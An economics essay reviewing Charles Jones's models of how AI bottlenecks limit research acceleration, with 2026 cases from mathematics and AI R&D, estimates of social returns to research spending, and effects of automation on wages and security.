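The comparison assumes that growth stays at 2.6 per cent, but a single improvement in AI would not keep it there. Jones notes that when φ is below 1, the effect on growth is larger at first than later. With the values of φ from the first section, −0.6 and −1.7, a one-off gain of 44 per cent would eventually leave productivity 26 or 14 per cent higher, respectively, than it would otherwise have been, and growth would return to its old rate. To sustain 2.6 per cent growth for 150 years, AI would have to keep improving or taking over more tasks.

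### How strong the bottlenecks are

These figures all depend heavily on θ. If θ is −0.5, perfect machines could make progress 3.4 times as fast without taking over any human tasks, and they would need to take over about 30 per cent of those tasks to make it ten times as fast. If θ is −4, the corresponding figures are 1.7 times and 76 per cent.

Jones's value of −1 comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields by comparing research teams with different members. θ was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median one. Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people and not the machines, but argues that the same principles apply.

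That conclusion may be premature, because evidence that a weak colleague can hold back a paper doesn't show what would happen if one step became almost effortless. Scientists might then reorganise their projects around that step, for example by running thousands of simulations to choose a single experiment. If so, bottlenecks would weaken over time, and θ would be closer to 0 in the long run than the study implies. As a better test, Jones suggests giving researchers different amounts of AI help on different tasks and measuring the effect on the finished work.

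His other evidence is less formal. Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the speed of a whole system as a harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, which corresponds to θ = −1. This fits research that follows a fixed series of steps, though many projects can skip or replace steps. Jones also points out that statistical software does in a minute what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have advanced dramatically faster. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight almost without limit, but astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter.

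Like the comparison between computing power and economic growth, these comparisons don't rule out that progress would have been slower without the tools. Jones also admits that it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics. Still, the examples make it implausible that a huge improvement in one important task is enough to transform a field.

A comment on the paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) examines research spending and the history of particle physics. As Jones reports it, computers vastly improved some of the physicists' central tasks, but people still perform a large share of the important work. One reason is that new tools create new tasks for people. The model leaves out these new tasks because its list of tasks is fixed. If every powerful instrument also gives researchers more to design, check and interpret, the automation share could stay the same even as machines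 take over old tasks.

The model also holds wages and machine prices fixed and measures progress per dollar. This is reasonable for a single laboratory, and Jones defends it more generally because research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. But part of the gain comes from hiring more researchers with the money that cheap machines save. If all fields did this at once, they would compete for the same people. With a fixed number of researchers, the ceiling from perfect machines falls from 2.25 to 1.5, and tenfold progress requires machines to take on 61 per cent of human tasks instead of 53.

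### Evidence from working scientists

Jones expects the largest gains in fields where all the work already happens on a computer, such as pure mathematics and software, and modest gains in drug development and experimental physics. Scientists' reports suggest that bottlenecks are common. In a survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group, scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for people to verify AI's output. The model predicts this pattern when AI makes it easier to come up with ideas but not to run experiments.

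Publication counts are less informative. In 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues studied whether researchers post more papers after they start using language models. They dated the start to the first month in which software flagged one of a researcher's abstracts as AI-written. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that someone who posts more papers in a month is more likely to have at least one flagged, so this method tends to place the start of AI use in months that were productive anyway.

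### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has provided the clearest support for Jones's prediction. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow estimated in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that his field had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

We can't tell from the release date how long the work took. But even if it took a year, 30 years of progress in that time is a 30-fold acceleration. With the table's settings, this would require machines to take over at least 73 per cent of human tasks. A proper comparison would also need to include the cost of the computing, because the model measures progress per dollar.

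OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it attempted. In engineering, that failure rate would be disastrous. Jones gives the example of a rocket, which does not fly if 2 per cent of its parts fail, even though 98 per cent would be an excellent exam mark. But in mathematics, a proof of one theorem is valuable even if attempts at nine others fail. Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people need not spend much time on an AI's errors. Jones had noted in 2025 that AI could take on more of research if it learned to verify its own work.

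Later in October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any multiple of n, and supplied a Lean proof. Anthropic released its own refutation, and two computer scientists soon posted simpler versions of the argument.

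This was a major theoretical result with almost no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the fastest version of the algorithm tries every possible answer unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the method that practical solvers already use. Jones's model requires a choice of which outcome to measure. If the outcome is theorems proved, AI has greatly sped up progress here, but it has not sped up progress at all if the outcome is the speed of real software for 3-SAT.

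Human understanding is another possible measure of progress, and it may have improved less than the number of theorems. Many mathematicians complained that OpenAI's papers were badly written. Fortnow replied in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that human papers are often hard to follow too. As a student, he once checked every step of a difficult proof but could not tell his adviser the idea behind it. Reading and explaining proofs could become the bottleneck in mathematics, though AI can help with that too.

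### AI research in 2026

Research on AI itself also takes place on computers, and faster progress there could spread to every other field. Jones suggests using AI benchmarks to measure the automation share. His example is PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system scored 21 per cent in 2025, which is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

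METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at actual progress instead of test scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

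A doubling is large by the standards of research, but it does not contradict Jones. It is below 2.25, the maximum in the model from better machines alone, with θ at −1 and no further automation. It is also compatible with weak bottlenecks and an AI that is only moderately useful. A sustained rise to four or five times the old pace would be more informative, because under strong bottlenecks it would mean AI had taken over a considerable share of the researchers' own tasks.

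Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects such a rise soon. He notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But bottlenecks can be hard to see in advance. A shortage of computing power for experiments may not slow researchers much while they spend most of their time writing code, but it could become the main constraint once writing code takes almost no time. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusion.

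Recent models differ from Jones's mainly in that AI progress raises the share of tasks that are automated. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1 per cent improvement in the technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage, so bottlenecks weaken as AI advances instead of staying fixed. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which may be the most important bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that automation could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but also lists long training runs among the possible limits on the pace.

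According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the product of three quantities must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself, as in the condition for a growth explosion with partial automation. The quantities are the return to AI research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI's capabilities to the resulting discoveries. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive. There is almost no evidence on whether it did, because studies of AI assistance typically compare people with and without AI, whereas the condition depends on the difference between one model and the next.

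## What society and workers gain from innovation

The value of speeding up research depends on how much society gains from the money it spends on research. Jones and Summers (2022) estimate this social return, the benefit per dollar to everyone and not only to the investor, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, a chapter first circulated in 2020. Jones worked for Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard University, at the US Treasury during the Asian financial crisis.

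### Adding up the benefits of research

Much of the benefit of a new idea goes to people who did not pay to develop it. Competitors copy it, customers get more from it than they pay for, and later researchers build on it. Society gains less when a firm uses a barely better product to take customers from a rival, or when several teams race to the same result.

Economists usually measure these spillovers one study at a time. In 1958 Zvi Griliches found that each dollar spent on developing hybrid corn returned $7, but hybrid corn was a success and economists rarely study failures. Other economists compare firms' productivity with the research of related firms, which misses distant effects. For example, satellite navigation depends on Einstein's general relativity, but comparing neighbouring industries would not reveal that connection.

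Jones and Summers treat the whole economy as a single project, so they do not need to trace spillovers. Total research spending covers failures and duplicated work, and total income includes the spillovers, with one firm's gain at a rival's expense cancelling out. They then suppose that stopping all research would stop growth in income per head.

Suppose income is 100 today and people discount future income at 5 per cent a year. If income grows at 1.8 per cent a year, all future income is worth 100/(0.05 − 0.018), or 3,125. Without growth, it is worth 100/0.05, or 2,000, so research contributes 1,125. Research takes 2.7 per cent of income, and its present cost is 2.7/0.032, or about 84. Each dollar therefore returns about $13. In general:

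benefit per dollar = (g/r) / (x/y)

Here g is the growth rate of income per head, r is the discount rate and x/y is the share of output spent on public and private research. The long-run US averages are 1.8 per cent for g and 2.7 per cent for x/y. The discount rate is more a matter of choice. The return is $19 at the UK government's rate of 3.5 per cent and $9.50 at the US government's rate of 7 per cent. Dividing 1.8 by 2.7 gives the equivalent annual rate of return, 67 per cent.

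The calculation assumes that research produces all growth in income per head, which is generous. Many ideas also raise income only after someone builds them into new equipment. A better chip design, for example, is useless until a factory makes the chip. Net private investment averages 4 per cent of US output. Adding it to research spending raises the total cost to 6.7 per cent and lowers the return to about $5. The table shows the effect of each adjustment on its own.

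| Adjustment | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Leave out growth that comes from extra capital | $8.90 |
| Add net private investment to the costs | $5.30 |
| Add all investment that raises capital per person | $4.00 |
| Delay the benefits by 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Delay the benefits by 20 years | $4.90 |
| Add venture capital to the costs | $12.00 |
| Add firms' other innovation costs, using a European survey | $7.30 |
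| Correct growth for inflation overstated by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |
| Include the value of longer lives | $15.80 to $31.90 |
| Use the G7 countries instead of the US | $17.60 |
| Use the OECD countries instead of the US | $31.80 |

The corrections for health and inflation are plausible, because better medicine and better products do not fully show up in measured income. The OECD figure is harder to accept, because it relies on income per head growing by 3.5 per cent a year since 2000, which is too fast for rich countries unless that rate includes inflation.

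Jones and Summers settle on a return of $5 per dollar spent as a conservative estimate, say that accounting for health or inflation could raise it to $10 or $20, and find it difficult to get below $4. But two of their own assumptions together lower the return to $2. The first, which they consider as a possibility, is that half of growth needs no investment, as when workers get better with practice. The second is that all investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost.

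The estimate that society gets at least $5 back per dollar includes capital investment in the costs, so about 40 cents of each dollar goes to research and 60 cents to equipment. In his April 2026 talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones described it as the return on every dollar society puts into research. The $4 to $20 range averages over public and private research, but ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, presented it as a return on government money.

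### The return on the next dollar

Governments deciding whether to spend more on research need to know the return on the next dollar. That return may be lower than the average if extra researchers duplicate existing work or find ideas that others would soon have found. Jones and Summers estimate it at between $3.70 and $11.40 before the other adjustments, depending on φ, the effect of past progress on the next step.

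Their estimate assumes that research effort grows only as fast as the US labour force, at 2 per cent a year. To match actual growth when φ is below about −0.1, they have to assume that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. If it instead exactly doubles progress, and research effort has grown as fast as the figures in the first section imply, their formula gives about $8.50 when φ is −0.6 and $6.80 when φ is −1.7. Including net private investment in the costs would reduce both to roughly $3.

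Returns also differ greatly between kinds of research. *May 2025 Updates* (Clancy 2025) describes an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that non-military government research returns 140 to 210 per cent a year. This can be consistent with an overall average of 67 per cent, because such research is only about 20 per cent of the total. If private research returns 55 per cent and military research 25 per cent, the weighted average is 71 per cent.

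The match gives some support to the assumption that research causes most growth. If research caused only 40 per cent of growth, Jones and Summers's average would be 27 per cent, far below what these separate estimates imply. But the separate estimates come from statistical comparisons that could be wrong, and they measure the effect of additional spending, not the average.

### A more cautious calculation

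Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, reworked the calculation for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, to judge whether a charity should fund research or give cash to the very poor. He assumed that a given percentage rise in income helps everyone equally, so an extra $50 helps someone living on $500 a year as much as an extra $5,000 helps someone living on $50,000.

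In his simplest example, a donor spends $20 billion on research, 1 per cent of the world total. Productivity grows by 1.01 per cent that year instead of 1 per cent, and 8 billion people are 0.01 per cent richer for the next 50 years. This does as much good as making 400 million people 10 per cent richer for one year. The donor could achieve the same by giving $50 to each of 400 million people who live on $500 a year.

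Davidson then makes the example more realistic. He credits research with 40 per cent of productivity growth and assumes that the world as a whole eventually gets 70 per cent of the benefit of progress in the leading countries. Higher productivity also leads people to invest in more machines, which multiplies the gain by 1.5. Counting benefits beyond 50 years raises the result, but allowing for ideas getting harder to find lowers it by a similar amount. Overall, a dollar spent on research scores 45 on a scale where giving a dollar to someone on $50,000 a year scores 1 and giving it to the very poor scores 100. Open Philanthropy's bar for grants in global health and wellbeing was about 1,000.

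This result is compatible with a return of $5 per dollar. Research can produce several dollars of income and still do less good than cash, because much of that income goes to people who are fairly well off. Davidson concludes that the returns are high, but doubts that faster innovation should be society's main priority. Campaigning for skilled immigration or better science policy might achieve far more per dollar than paying for research directly. He also leaves out the harm research can do, for example through experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and warns that including it could reverse the conclusion.

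### Jones's case for more research funding

Jones has called investment in science and innovation "perhaps the world's greatest market failure". In Statecraft's *Does Anyone in Government Care About Productivity Growth?*, he compares a discovery to switching on a light in a dark room. Everyone can then see, but the person who found the switch captures little of the value. Companies therefore invest too little, especially in basic science, which rarely leads directly to a product.

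The United States spends less than 3 per cent of its output on research, and Jones thinks it could easily double this. When he gave the interview, public funding was near a 70-year low as a share of the economy. Some policy advocates would rather improve how the government spends its existing budget, since a larger one seems unlikely. Jones favours both a larger budget and better spending, but he would not delay new funding until someone works out how best to use it. He doubts that experts can predict which projects will succeed, so he would fund many kinds of people and ideas. Scientists are on average 44 or 45 when they first lead a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and he is open to giving more to young scientists.

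Larger research budgets are politically difficult, so Jones is especially excited by AI that gets more progress from each research dollar. If each dollar produced 1.44 times as much progress, as in an earlier example, the effect would be like raising US research spending from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent of output, provided the extra money was as productive as the rest.

But the prospect of powerful AI can also make today's research less valuable. Davidson points out that if AI will greatly accelerate discovery at a fixed date whatever we do now, it would soon find many of the ideas that extra research today would produce. Research that makes such AI arrive sooner could be worth far more, but in that case Open Philanthropy thought money was better spent on reducing the risks from AI than on speeding it up.

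### Why workers might want very good machines

In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, March 2026), Jones explains why he expects workers to share in the gains from innovation. If all the gains went to the people who own the machines, workers could be worse off despite a high return to society. In the 18th century, 80 to 90 per cent of American workers were in agriculture, and now fewer than 2 per cent are. Machines took almost all the jobs that existed then, yet real income per worker is now about 25 times higher.

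His explanation is Baumol's cost disease, which in this case helps workers. Very productive machines make their output cheap, so income shifts to the tasks that people still do. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Even if harvesters made the corn free, the bag would be only 2.5 per cent cheaper. Most of the price covers transport, processing, packaging and shops, which still need many workers. Jones said in his April talk, "Bottlenecks save labor." They protect wages, but they also slow growth by limiting what AI can add to the economy.

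The formal basis for the argument is the model described earlier from Jones and Liu's *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). In that model, automation raises capital's share of income and better machines lower it.

A small example using the task model shows how these forces affect wages. Suppose people do every task at first and machines then take over a share a of them. Let m be the cost of having a machine do a task, as a fraction of what a person originally cost. If θ is −1 and anyone can buy more machines at the same price, then:

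wage = [(1 − a√m)/(1 − a)]², and workers' share of income = 1 − a√m

The wage is in terms of what it can buy, and it starts at 1. If machines take over half of the tasks, the results are:

| Machine's cost per task | Average wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of a person's | 1.11 | 53% |
| 50% | 1.67 | 65% |
| 10% | 2.84 | 84% |
| 1% | 3.61 | 95% |

Machines take over the same tasks in every row. If machines are only slightly cheaper than people, nearly half of all income shifts from workers to the machines' owners, and wages rise 11 per cent. If machines are 100 times cheaper, wages rise more than threefold and workers keep almost all the income. This is why Jones says we should hope that AI is far better than people at any job it takes over.

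### Mediocre AI and limited machines

Jones's nightmare case is AI that is barely good enough to replace people. In Kellogg Insight's July 2026 podcast *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the host asks him about a company that replaces its call-centre staff with AI that gives worse service but saves just enough money to be worthwhile. Workers lose their jobs, customers get annoyed, and almost nobody benefits. Jones agrees that this is what he means, but considers it unlikely to be typical, because computers are fast and electricity costs much less than wages, so AI that can do a task at all will probably do it much more cheaply.

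The table above, however, shows average wages rising even with mediocre machines. Wages fall only if something else goes wrong, such as a shortage of machines. Suppose there are two machines for every worker and no one can build more, with θ still at −1. If automation spreads from 50 to 60 per cent of tasks, output in the task model rises by 10 per cent but wages fall by 22 per cent. More workers compete for the remaining human tasks, while machine owners earn more because machines are scarce. The effect on wages therefore depends partly on whether society can build machines as quickly as it finds uses for them.

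History is only partly reassuring. Jones says that labour still receives about two-thirds of US income, but official figures in Autor and Kausik's *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) show its share falling from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. A smaller share need not mean lower wages, since the wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share accounted for 16 per cent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that accompanied it raised output.

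That number is doubtful because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so it changes with the unit used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and note that a falling share would directly reduce wages if it came from companies' market power. Their general point holds despite these problems, but it means that we can't infer what is happening to wages from whether the share is rising or falling.

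Averages also don't show what happens to people who lose their jobs. In 1830, English farm labourers rioted against threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Jones points out that there were few if any riots in areas with other jobs. He therefore thinks it matters a great deal how fast automation happens and whether people can move to new work. In the podcast, he supports retraining and accepts that moving for work can mean leaving one's family and home region. He also says that a richer society should be able to compensate those who lose, but that US policy offers almost no compensation.

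### If no human tasks remain

The most serious objection is that AI may eventually do the bottleneck tasks too. Jones's argument depends on people remaining essential for some tasks, and the history of farming doesn't show that they will. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because harvesters could not do the work there. AI that learns new tasks as quickly as people do might also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers move to.

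In the example above, workers have the most to lose when wages are highest, so rising wages would be a poor sign that they were safe. If machines are 100 times cheaper and do 90 per cent of tasks, the average wage is 83 times its original level, because people are scarce in the tasks that remain. If machines can then do those tasks too, that scarcity ends and the wage falls back to its original level. It falls no further in this model because a worker can still produce everything by hand.

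Jones recognises that workers would then receive a vanishing share of income, but he still expects their absolute living standards to stay the same or improve. A shoemaker who competes with machines earns less per pair, but everything they buy is cheaper too. This depends on people being able to get the materials they need. Land and energy may not become cheap if machine owners also want them, and an hour of human work could then buy less than before.

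Some formal models imply a better outlook for wages than for labour's share of income. In Mookherjee and Ray's *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*, people can accumulate any number of machines but cannot copy themselves. Labour's share falls to zero as machines accumulate, but wages can keep rising because machines displace labour gradually.

Jones thinks full automation is far off, since it would require machines that excel at every physical and mental task and people who want robots to serve them in almost everything. If it happens, he expects politics to decide who benefits. He doubts that a society could remain stable if a few people owned everything, and notes that the labourers' riots of 1830 added to the pressure for the Great Reform Act of 1832. But the labourers had some power because their work was still necessary, and people whose work no one needs may find it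 harder to force a similar change.

### Security risks

Jones is more worried about security than about the economy. In his April 2026 talk, he said AI might help small groups build biological weapons, or help hackers attack the financial system by finding flaws in software. He was also concerned about autonomous weapons, which many countries are developing.

The social return on research includes such dangers only if they have already reduced measured income. With the inputs Jones and Summers use, all future income is worth about 31 years of current income. If a year's research added a risk of between 1 and 2 per cent of losing all future income, that risk would cancel the research's entire benefit. Past research has done far more good than harm, as Jones says, but an average over past technologies is weak evidence about one that could help small groups kill very large numbers of people.

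International rules could reduce these risks, but Jones expects countries to find it harder to agree on them. As globalisation weakens and the great powers return to open rivalry, each has more reason to build AI weapons and less reason to accept limits on its own AI.
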